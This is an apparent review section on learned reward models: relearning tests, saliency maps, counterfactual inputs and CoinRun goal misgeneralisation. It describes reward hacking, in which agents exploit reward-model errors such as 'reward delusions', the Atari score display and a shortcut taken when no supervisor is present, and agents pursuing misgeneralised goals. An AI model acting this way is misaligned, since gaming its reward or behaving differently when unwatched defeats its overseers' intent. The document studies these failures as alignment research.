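McKinney and colleagues' main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for large actions. A simulated rater made 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread evenly across 50 rounds. The researchers varied the first agent's total training budget from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons the same. The agent trained for 20,000 steps between rounds with the smaller budget and 160,000 with the larger one. They ran the loop ten times at each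 budget and trained five new agents on each frozen reward model, or 50 new agents per budget.

A larger budget improved the first agents but made the new agents worse. The first agent's performance would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a reward model.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons were mostly between clips of high-reward behaviour. A first agent with a large budget learns to run well early on, so most of its clips show good running. Suppose it soon reaches a speed of 9 or 10. The reward model then gets plenty of evidence that 10 is better than 9 but little evidence that 1 is better than 0, and a new agent starts at 0. The coverage bound in the previous section concerned a policy's final behaviour, but a new agent also needs reliable rewards while it learns.

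The data fit this explanation. The clips covered a wide range of true rewards in an example run with the small budget, but clustered at the top of the range in one with the large budget. McKinney and colleagues did not test the idea directly, such as by adding clips of clumsy running to the large-budget data. Because their learning curves show only the new agents' true returns, it is also unclear how the agents failed. They may have received poor guidance at the start and never learned to run, or they may have found bad behaviour with a high predicted reward, as in the Atari games. These problems would call for different remedies.

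### False rewards in unvisited states

The cause is clearer in a second experiment, called "stay inside". A wall with a two-cell gap divides a 20-by-20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The grid is small enough to compute a near-optimal policy directly for any reward. McKinney and colleagues did this for the frozen reward models instead of training new agents by trial and error, so poor exploration cannot explain the failures.

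The first agents mostly stayed inside the room, so the comparisons contained little about the outside. The network also had a separate input for every cell, which gave it little basis for guessing a cell's reward from its neighbours. Some unvisited cells got high predicted rewards by accident, which McKinney and colleagues call "reward delusions". If one of these exceeds the predicted reward of every familiar cell, the best policy under the learned reward may be to leave the room for that cell and stay there.

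Across 20 runs with a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the first agents, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the outputs of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the corresponding first agent. The first agents performed about the same with one network or five, so evaluating only them would not have shown the benefit of averaging.

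Averaging works here because the five networks make similar predictions where they have data and different errors where they have none. Suppose the best familiar cell has a predicted reward of 10, and the predictions for 200 unvisited cells are independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. The highest of the 200 will be about 11 on average, which is enough to attract the new agent. If five networks make independent errors, averaging their predictions reduces the standard deviation to 4/√5, or about 1.8, and the highest prediction to about 4.9. Averaging fails if the networks share an error, as they might when two features always occur together in the data. McKinney and colleagues tested it only in the grid world, though researchers later tried ensembles on language models.

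The experiments have other limits. The true rewards were simple (HalfCheetah's is close to a linear function of the network's inputs), and McKinney and colleagues do not know whether the Atari failures have the same causes. The evidence that a better first agent can result in a worse reward model comes from a single robot task. In a smaller grid, where the agent had to reach a corner, extra training for the first agent did not significantly harm the new ones. The EPIC distance between the learned and true rewards started to grow after 400,000 steps, but the policies did not get worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small world the first agent either finds the best policy in every round or fails completely, which leaves little room for a gradual decline.

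### Relearning tests in 2025 and 2026

McKinney and colleagues called for more evaluations of this kind. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that deliberate relearning tests are still uncommon, although many experiments train a policy on a frozen reward model for other reasons.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) deliberately tests whether a learned reward can train new agents. The method starts with a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction from comparisons. New agents trained on the corrected rewards came close to the best possible performance in simulations of road traffic, pandemic restrictions and blood glucose control. But when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained the new glucose agents for much longer than the agents used while learning the correction, performance got worse. They recommend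 training new agents for the same number of steps as the original ones. This is sensible, but it means the reward is reliable only up to a certain amount of optimisation.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) ran a milder test in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They froze a reward model after an initial phase and continued training the same agent on it. The agent matched one trained on the true reward in five of seven tasks. One exception was a grid world in which the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present. The supervisor was always present in the initial phase but only half the time afterwards, so the reward model was never trained on a state without one. Nine of the ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. In another task, with a simulated ant, the predicted return in one run rose far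 above anything achievable while the true performance collapsed. The average over ten runs barely changed, which is a reason to examine relearning results run by run.

Reward models have been reused in a different way with language models. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) trains a reward model and a language model in turns. A reward model trained this way with Llama-3-8B-Instruct then helped to train another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored up to 4.8 points higher on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 than it did with the original reward model. This is encouraging, but Mistral-7B-Instruct was already a capable assistant and had only one round of training, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents trained from scratch.

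In *offline* reinforcement learning, a new policy learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, and freezing the reward model is routine. *PrefMoE* (2026), for example, fits a reward model to human comparisons, uses it to label the recordings and then trains a policy on them. The policy collects no new behaviour during training, so it has less opportunity to find and exploit the reward model's errors. This may help explain why, across 12 offline tasks in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences produced policies of similar quality. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) lets new agents act in the environment while they train on preference models learned from recorded data, but its purpose is to compare learning algorithms.

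Other researchers still update the reward model and the policy together, as in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026). Testing the finished reward separately by training a new policy can take too many resources. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rejects policy training as an evaluation method for this reason, since its tasks are long. It instead measures how well the learned reward ranks a set of trajectories, on the grounds that this accounts for all of them, not just the highest-ranked. That is a fair argument if the set is varied enough to include the behaviour a new policy would reach.

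## Saliency maps and edited inputs: a first look inside reward models, 2020

Training a new agent on a frozen reward model to find the model's faults takes a lot of compute, and a poor result does not show what the model learned instead of the task. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tried to find out by studying reward models directly. As far as they knew, nobody had applied the tools for interpreting neural networks to a reward function. In the closest earlier work, from 2019, Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos fitted decision trees to a reward function and interpreted the trees. But the trees only approximate the function and may leave out the errors that matter. EPIC could not replace direct study either, because it measures distance from the true reward, and people mostly learn rewards when they cannot write the true one down.

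### Why a reward might be easier to read than a policy

Michaud and colleagues expected the advantage of studying rewards over policies to increase as agents become more capable. Policies may get harder to follow, but the complexity of what people want should stay fixed or grow slowly. They illustrated this with an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which a visitor to a strange city gets a lift to the airport from a local friend. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but can predict that the car will reach the airport. The goal is easier to describe than the route, which depends on the whole street map. Michaud and colleagues did not expect human goals to be simple, since simple goals would not need to be learned.

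*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) similarly argues that a reward can be simpler to learn than a policy, an idea it traces to work on inverse reinforcement learning from 2000. In a maze, a reward model only has to check that a route reaches the goal without passing through a wall, while a policy has to give the right direction in every cell. The researchers trained a summary-writing language model directly on human comparisons, then trained a reward model on the same comparisons and used it to rank 25 new summaries for each prompt. Further training on the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries improved the language model, even though no one had supplied new judgements. The paper suggests that the comparisons may have been enough to learn a fairly simple reward but not enough to learn the more complicated policy directly.

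Both arguments are about the reward that people intend. A network trained on examples of that reward may learn a different rule, which need not be simple.

### Gradients, blurring and edited inputs

Michaud and colleagues used three methods, all of which relate a reward model's output to its input and not to feature directions inside the network. *Gradient saliency* measures how fast the predicted reward R changes as one pixel gets slightly brighter:

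saliency of pixel i = |∂R/∂xᵢ|

If R = 4x₁ + 0.1x₂, where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the saliency is 4 for the first pixel and 0.1 for the second. A *saliency map* shows these values across the whole image. Saliency only measures the effect of tiny changes in brightness. Suppose the output is 1 when a certain pixel's brightness is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. At a brightness of 0.9 the saliency is zero, although blacking out the pixel would change the output from 1 to 0.

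Some refinements of this method produce attractive maps that have little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced two tests that check whether a map changes when researchers randomise the network's weights or the labels in its training data. Plain gradients passed and a popular refinement called Guided Backprop failed, which was one reason for Michaud and colleagues to use plain gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened this evidence by finding that results on the weight test depend on the task, and that both methods pass on tasks designed to control for this.

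An *occlusion map* shows the effect of larger changes. Michaud and colleagues took their version from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, who had used it on policies and value functions. It blurs one small region of the image at a time and records how much the output changes:

altered image = (1 − M) × original image + M × blurred image

M is close to 1 at the centre of the chosen region and fades to 0 around it, so the rest of the picture stays sharp. Blurring the ball in Pong mostly makes its position uncertain. Covering the region with a grey square would be simpler, but it would add edges and a colour that the network may respond to.

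Gradients suit images in which each pixel has its own meaning, such as a grid with one pixel per cell. Blurring is better for Atari, where objects cover many pixels and a single pixel may not matter. Michaud and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLift and Shapley values, but these worked poorly on their reward models.

The last method is to edit an input by hand, even into something that could never occur, and see what the reward model outputs. These edited inputs, called *counterfactual* inputs, take longer to make than saliency maps, so Michaud and colleagues used the maps to guess what the model computes and the edited inputs to test that guess.

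### One goal in two possible places

CoinFlipGoal is a small gridworld that the reward model receives as greyscale images of 11 by 11 pixels. At the start of each episode, a goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it covers the block, and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues trained the reward model by regression on the true rewards from an expert's play. This should be easier than learning from human judgements, which are noisy and often biased. The model's predictions on CoinFlipGoal closely matched the true reward.

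For each move, the reward model received one image from before the move and one from after it. The true rule requires both, because the agent hides the goal block when it stands on it. The earlier image shows where the goal is, and the later one shows whether the agent is standing there. But the gradients were far larger for the later image than for the earlier one, so the model could hardly be following the true rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible after the move and 1 otherwise.

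In CoinFlipGoal this shortcut always gives the right answer, because there is only one block and it disappears only when the agent stands on it. More games of the same kind could not have distinguished the two rules, so Michaud and colleagues edited the images to break the link between the block disappearing and the agent standing on it.

| Edited input | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
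| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent on one of them | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | A large negative number |

The first two results match the guess. The third goes further, since a strict rule about whether any block is visible would give 0. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the model is better described as penalising the presence of goal blocks than as rewarding their absence. Ordinary test data could not have exposed this penalty, because with one block in play the model's output is near 1 when no block is visible and near 0 when one is.

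### Wrong outputs and a good policy

The next test used a new environment called TwoGoals, which had a goal block in each of the two positions and a true reward of 1 for reaching either. The learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached one block, because the other was still visible, and slightly negative when the agent was anywhere else. Anyone who checked these outputs against the true reward would have rejected the model.

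Yet policies trained on the learned reward did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward in both TwoGoals and CoinFlipGoal, probably because the model's outputs were wrong but still in the right order. Standing on a goal scored higher than standing anywhere else, so an agent maximizing its score still had to go to a goal.

This was partly luck. Michaud and colleagues imagined adding an object to the environment that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. With no block visible, the learned reward would be close to 1 wherever the agent went, but the true return would be 0. If the grid had two goals, removing both would earn a higher learned reward than reaching one, because the other would still be visible. They did not build this environment, but the reward model had already given a reward close to 1 to an edited image with no goal block.

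The reward model and its shortcut are the same in all these cases. Whether the shortcut does any harm depends on what the agent can do, which cannot be determined from a gradient or a few edited images.

### The score on the screen

For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues again trained reward models on the true reward, which was 1 whenever the player scored and 0 otherwise. The models took the latest four frames as input. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, blurring the ball usually changed the prediction most. This makes sense, since the player can score only when the ball is near the bricks. In the submarine game Seaquest, the score display affected the prediction most consistently.

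Breakout also displays a score, but it updates the score one step after the player earns the reward, too late to be useful. Seaquest updates it at once, so a reward model can do well by detecting that the score's pixels have changed, without being able to read the digits or recognize events in the game. Christiano and colleagues had foreseen this in 2017 and blacked out the score in all seven of their Atari games, as well as the speedometer in Enduro and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score from Atari tests of reward learning.

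They then removed the score from both games without retraining the reward models. The Breakout model's output stayed the same, while the Seaquest model's became much noisier, as the maps had suggested. Finally, they trained policies on the true and learned rewards for 10 million steps and measured the true return.

| Game | Return after training on the true reward | Return after training on the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
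|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The saliency maps would have predicted these returns poorly. They suggested that removing the score would hurt the Seaquest policy but not the Breakout policy, yet the return from training on the learned reward fell by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout. Relative to training on the true reward, the Seaquest model did better without the score, its main feature, than with it. The Breakout model's output depended on the ball, as it should, but the policy trained on it earned well under half as much as one trained on the true reward.

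These comparisons are rough. The table has one figure per condition and no measure of the variation between runs, which is often large in reinforcement learning. Removing the score also changes what the policy sees, and even policies trained on the true reward, which had not changed, did worse without the score. Still, the results don't support the idea that a reward model will produce a good policy if its output depends on the right object, or a useless policy if its output has become noisy.

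### Maps as a source of guesses

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, had already criticised how researchers interpreted saliency maps of policies. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on such maps, and only three had any further experimental support. In Breakout, for example, a gap in the bricks is often bright on the map, and a popular interpretation was that agents learn to aim the ball at it. When Atrey and colleagues flipped the brick pattern from left to right, the bright region did not move with the gap.

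Atrey and colleagues also tested the score display in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, where the score was often as salient as the agent's own character. They froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, by an amount that depended on the edit, and often died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. So the map correctly marked the score as important but did not show which edits did a lot of damage and which did little.

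Atrey and colleagues recommend treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses that need separate tests, which is how Michaud and colleagues used them in CoinFlipGoal. But according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers still typically make maps of a few states for a single agent and interpret them by eye.

### Large changes and harmful changes

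The main difficulty that Michaud and colleagues found would have remained even with better maps. Saliency methods measure the importance of a change in a network's output by its size. This is reasonable for an image classifier, but a policy depends on how rewards compare with one another.

Suppose a delivery robot can leave a parcel at the customer's door, at a neighbour's door or at the depot, and the reward model scores these 1, 0.9 and 0. An input change that multiplies every score by 100 raises the score for the customer's door by 99, but the robot still goes there. Another input change that swaps the two highest scores moves each by only 0.1, and every parcel goes to the neighbour. If we judge importance by how much the scores move, the harmless input change looks 990 times as important as the harmful one.

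The same is true over many steps. Multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies every policy's return by 100, so the policies stay in the same order. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states changes where the agent should end up, even if the two rewards were almost equal. (If the original scores were accurate, a swap between near-equals would also cost very little. It does serious harm when the scores are close but the true rewards are not.)

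Michaud and colleagues call their methods conservative because the methods flag major changes in a reward model along with many irrelevant ones. The methods can also miss faults. A swap like the robot's would barely show on a saliency map, and a map of a CoinFlipGoal image cannot reveal a problem with an object that is not in the image. Michaud and colleagues warn that missed faults could give engineers a false sense of security. They suggest looking for measures of change that ignore harmless differences, possibly starting from EPIC.

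Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, removed some of the harmless differences between rewards before inspecting them. Potential shaping never changes how a reward ranks policies, so they searched all shaped versions of a reward for the simplest one, such as the one whose values are closest to zero on average. They started with a reward of 1 at the goal of a ten-by-ten gridworld and added several kinds of shaping, including a random one that made the reward look meaningless. The search recovered something close to the original reward each time.

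The method worked less well on learned rewards. A reward model trained on preferences in the same gridworld still looked very noisy afterwards, and one from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning was even further from the true reward. Jenner and Gleave infer that these models had not simply learned a complicated but valid version of the true reward, so the remaining noise is probably real error. This leaves open whether the error would mislead a policy, since the shortcut in CoinFlipGoal was a real error too.

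### Edited behaviour and edited text

Another weakness of hand-edited images is that some of them could never occur. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, edit the agent's actions instead. Their method starts from the first state of a stretch of behaviour and finds a different sequence of actions that leads to a different average reward. A person can then compare the two sequences, for instance a car driving straight and one swerving. Both can occur, and both show the combined effects of several steps.

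Wehner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where an agent rescues people from a burning building. In place of a human reader, they trained a second neural network to predict the learned reward from the paired examples. Its predictions for new behaviour improved but remained imperfect. The method is also limited to examples of possible behaviour. In CoinFlipGoal, no series of actions removes the goal block from the grid, so the method could not have produced the edited image that gave the clearest warning about the goal-destroying object.

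With language models, editing an input means rewriting an answer, and it is hard to change only one thing. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured how much reward models favour qualities such as positive sentiment. A language model asked to make a negative review positive will often correct the spelling as well, so the change in score mixes the two effects. They therefore rewrite the review twice, first to positive and then back to negative, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. Suppose the original scores 2, the positive rewrite 5 and the negative rewrite 4. Comparing the positive rewrite with the original would put the effect of positive sentiment at 3 points. Comparing it with the negative rewrite puts the effect at 1 point, and the other 2 points come from changes such as better spelling. The correction is exact on average if the side effects are the same in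 both directions and change the score by the same amount whatever the sentiment.

This method requires someone to choose which quality to examine. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, instead train a language model to propose explanations. Given two answers and the reward model's preference, the explainer describes behaviour that may have earned the higher score, such as breaking a process into ordered steps. Another language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher score should fall. Across three reward models, both happened for 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' proposals, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. Some of the failures may be due to the rewriting rather than the explanations.

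The explanations that survived were still useful for repairing reward models. For the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they pointed to features including padding, polished wording and unjustified confidence. He and colleagues added these features to the worse answers in human comparisons and retrained the model to still prefer the better answers. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7, compared with 76.2 after training on the same amount of ordinary data. They did not train a policy on the repaired reward model.

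## Feature directions in CoinRun, 2020 to 2023

Saliency maps and edited inputs relate a network's output to its input. In 2020, researchers began studying the computation in between, using an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. The agent trained on the game's true reward, not a reward model, so the learned predictor of reward in these studies is the agent's value function. Like a reward model's score, the value estimate may depend on the wrong object in the picture.

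### The game and the network

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with levels they have not trained on. A program generates each level at random. The agent starts at the far left and must get past lava, buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. Because the coin is always at the end of the level, getting the coin and getting to the end require the same behaviour.

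In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton, Nick Cammarata and colleagues trained a network on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. The network takes one 64×64-pixel image and outputs nine numbers that determine the policy, one for each action, and a tenth that estimates the value. The coin is the only reward, so the value is the probability of getting it, discounted for the time it takes. The discount factor was 0.999, so an agent certain to reach the coin in 100 steps should have a value of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

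The policy and the value estimate share every layer except the last. The agent chooses actions using the policy, not the value estimate. Training uses the value estimate to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The two outputs can in principle be inconsistent.

### From activations to directions

Hilton and colleagues focused on the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where features were much easier to interpret than in the others. This layer divides the picture into a grid and computes 32 activations, called *channels*, at each position.

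They first split the value estimate into contributions from these activations, using a method called *integrated gradients*. Let a be the layer's activations for some picture and F the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is F(a). The contribution of activation i is

attribution of aᵢ = aᵢ × (average of ∂F/∂aᵢ as all the activations rise together from 0 to a)

Suppose that F = a₁ × a₂, with a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 3, so the output is 6. Multiplying each activation by its gradient at that point gives 6 and 6, which add up to twice the output. Integrated gradients instead uses the average gradient along the path from zero, which is half as large, so it assigns 3 to each activation. Its attributions always add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the network's actual estimate and its estimate with the whole layer set to zero. An activation with a positive attribution raises the estimated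 chance of reaching the coin, and one with a negative attribution lowers it.

The next step reduced the 32 channels to a few directions. Hilton and colleagues computed attributions for a few thousand pictures and arranged them in a table M, with one row for each grid position in each picture and one column for each channel. *Non-negative matrix factorisation*, or NMF, approximates such a table as a product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

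M ≈ W × H

Each row of H is a feature direction, and each row of W contains the amounts of those directions in the corresponding row of M. With three channels, for example, the rows (4, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (0, 3, 1) and (0, 6, 2) are all multiples of two directions, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 1). Attributions can be negative, so the researchers put the positive and negative parts in separate rows.

NMF can also be applied to activations, but a channel can respond strongly to something that has no effect on the value. Applying NMF to attributions instead favours directions that affect the output. The directions it found were nearly *one-hot*, meaning that almost all the weight was on one channel, so NMF was mostly picking out the most relevant channels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) similarly found that, in an agent trained on that puzzle game, single channels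 tracked the agent's actions better than features from sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate way to find directions.

Hilton and colleagues labeled each direction by looking at the patches of game screen where it was most active. When they reduced the layer to four directions, these appeared to detect buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and either the agent or enemies moving right. Their version of the game shows the agent's speed as two grey squares in the top left corner, and the coin direction also responded strongly when the first square was white, which means that the agent is running right at full speed. Coins never appeared in the left half of the pictures, so the direction could respond to both without ambiguity.

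The labels helped explain some odd moments in play. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because the coin direction responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background next to a wall. At another point it dropped from 94% to 85%, mostly because the crouching agent activated the buzzsaw direction.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

These explanations depended on people interpreting pictures, so Hilton and colleagues also tested two directions by intervention. For a direction v, they edited the weights of the next layer so that it received

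a′ = a − (a·v / v·v) v

in place of a. This removes whatever part of the activations lies along v and leaves the rest alone. If a is (5, 2) and v is (1, 0), the next layer receives (0, 2). They then ran each edited network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed.

| Network | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other or several causes |
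|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

This is good evidence that the network uses the buzzsaw direction to detect buzzsaws. Removing it made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on the rest of the agent's play. The result is also evidence about the policy, although the researchers found the direction through the value function. Removing the direction did only 39% as much damage as hiding the buzzsaws (last row), so the network must have other ways of detecting them. Repeating the procedure raised that figure to around 50% at most before other abilities suffered.

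Hilton and colleagues did not remove the coin direction. Doing so would probably have revealed little about it, since an agent that could not detect coins would still run into one at the end of nearly every level.

"Understanding RL Vision" reports that attributions sometimes had the wrong sign, and suggests that this is because objects that always appear together can share credit in arbitrary ways. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the long wall behind it, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, and the result on ordinary levels would be the same. The earlier example of facts and citations had the same ambiguity, since any weights that added up to 1 fitted the data. A positive attribution for the coin on these levels therefore doesn't show what the value function would output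 if the coin were somewhere else.

The researchers also suggested that interpretable features tend to arise when the training data vary enough. When they trained agents on only 100 levels, two raters judged between 4% and 53% of the features interpretable, depending on the rater and the agent. With 100,000 levels, the range was 70% to 96%. The researchers called the hypothesis highly unproven, partly because the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on. CoinRun's level layouts vary a great deal, but the coin is always by the end wall.

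### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the coin from the end of the level. They trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. When they did collect it, they had usually run into it by chance on the way.

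*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the final version of the paper, gave this kind of failure its usual name, *goal misgeneralisation*. The failure occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. Under the 2021 version's definition, an agent has a goal if describing it as having one helps to predict what it will do, whether or not anything inside the network represents that goal.

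Throughout training, the agent received the reward for every coin and for nothing else, so this is not a case of a bad reward model. But the goal of reaching the end of the level would have earned the same rewards as the goal of getting the coin. Koch and colleagues suspect that training favoured the end of the level because "move right" is a simple rule.

Similar failures occurred in other games. An agent trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another agent, trained to fetch a yellow gem, nearly always chose a yellow star over a red gem. In a third game, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

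An agent that scores poorly on the changed levels may have the wrong goal, or it may just be less competent there. Koch and colleagues therefore counted two kinds of failure in CoinRun, one where the agent dies or gets stuck and one where it reaches the end without the coin. They also varied how often the coin was placed randomly during training, from 0% to 11% of the time, and the second kind of failure became rarer as the share rose. In a comment on the team's blog post, a reader called adamShimi pointed out that random placement just 2% of the time cut these failures to about a third. He also asked why the first kind had become more common, and suggested that the agent might learn from a few moved coins that running right is not enough before it has learned to do anything else well. Nobody seems to have tested this. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) makes a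 similar distinction by checking whether agents with a low true return are still good at pursuing the proxy goal.

The share of coins collected can be misleading without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a trivial program that only moved right, with or without jumping, got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

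### The coin direction on changed levels

Hilton and colleagues had found a coin direction with a positive effect on the value estimate, yet agents trained on the same game ran straight past coins. The value function might have put a high value on the coin while the policy ignored it, or both might have ignored it. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) tried to find out which. They first ran the network that Hilton and colleagues had published on levels with moved coins, and it ignored the coins too. Differences in what the agents had learned therefore could not fully explain the conflicting results.

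jbkjr and Langosco then applied the 2020 tools to the changed levels. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. When they ran NMF again on pictures from these levels, no direction stood out as a coin detector. Several directions had coins among their strongest examples, but together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They called this somewhat inconclusive, since the network was evidently sensitive to coins in some way that depended on their surroundings.

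In a test they considered clearer, they followed the value estimate through one complete run on a changed level. The estimate may have risen a little at the coin, but it rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view. They concluded that the value function and the policy had both come to favour the end of the level over the coin. One run is weak evidence for this, and adamShimi asked in the comments whether they had tried more.

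The 2022 version of the paper added gradient maps of the value function. The end wall had a large effect on the function in both ordinary and changed levels, while the coin did so only occasionally. Koch and colleagues concluded that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

### Hilton's reply

A technical comment on the 2021 post is signed Jacob_Hilton, the name of the 2020 study's first author, whom the post thanks for help with the tools. Hilton had no doubt about the behaviour and agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He raised four objections about what the experiments had established about the network's internals.

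The network was trained on the original CoinRun, but the levels with moved coins came from the version in Procgen, a later collection of games. That version does not have the grey speed squares, so the inputs were further from the training data than jbkjr and Langosco may have realised. This could matter a lot for the coin direction in particular, because it also responded to one of those squares. Moving the coins in the original game would control for the difference, as would using the network that Hilton and colleagues published for the Procgen version. Koch and colleagues provided this control for behaviour by training their own agents on Procgen levels, and those agents also ran past the coin. No published study appears to have repeated the analysis of directions without mixing the two versions.

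Hilton's second point is that jbkjr and Langosco used the changed levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. NMF keeps only the directions that account for most of the attribution. If the coin direction counted for less on the changed levels, NMF could have dropped it or merged it with others, even though the network still had it. For example, a list of eight directions would easily include one that accounts for 20% of the total attribution on ordinary levels, but would probably omit it if its share fell to 2% on the changed levels. The control is to choose the directions on ordinary levels, keep them fixed, and measure their attributions on the changed ones. This would take little work with the published tools, but neither the 2021 post nor the 2022 paper reports it, and jbkjr and Langosco did not answer in the comments.

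The third objection is that a drop in attribution could have two causes, because an attribution is an activation multiplied by an average gradient. Suppose the coin direction has an activation of 2 and an average gradient of 1.5 on ordinary levels, so its attribution is 3, and that the attribution falls to 0.3 on changed levels. The activation may have fallen to 0.2, which would mean that the early layers no longer detect a coin away from the wall. Or the activation may still be 2 while the gradient has fallen to 0.15, which would mean that the network still detects the coin but the later layers make little use of it. Hilton expected a mixture of both.

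Recording the activation of a fixed coin direction on ordinary and changed levels would do much to distinguish the two. A stronger control would be to copy the activation from an ordinary level into a changed one and see whether the value estimate rises. Comparing value estimates with and without a coin would not be enough, because that measures the combined effect of the early and late layers. Nobody seems to have published either control for CoinRun.

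Finally, Hilton warned about labelling directions by their strongest examples. A direction might have an activation of 5 at the edge of any platform, plus 0.5 if there is a coin nearby. Its strongest examples would all contain coins, even though a coin adds only a tenth as much activation as an edge. In the 2020 study, one direction's strongest examples all showed buzzsaws, but it often responded to platforms without any. The mixed directions in the 2021 post could therefore be ground or buzzsaw detectors with a slight sensitivity to coins. The same doubt applies to the 2020 coin direction, especially since it also responded to the agent's speed. Looking at examples from the whole range of activations would help, and so would comparing a direction's activation on the same picture with and without a coin. There is no sign that anyone has done this systematically for the CoinRun directions.

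The objections do not undermine the finding about behaviour, but what happened to the coin direction remains unknown. The evidence that the value function assigns higher value to the wall is of intermediate strength. Gradient maps support this claim independently of NMF, but they have the weaknesses of all such maps.

### Causal tests in a maze

The controls required by Hilton's third point exist for one of the cheese-seeking agents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always in the five-by-five area at the top right. They inspected 128 channels by eye at one layer about halfway through the network and found 11 that seemed to track the cheese's position.

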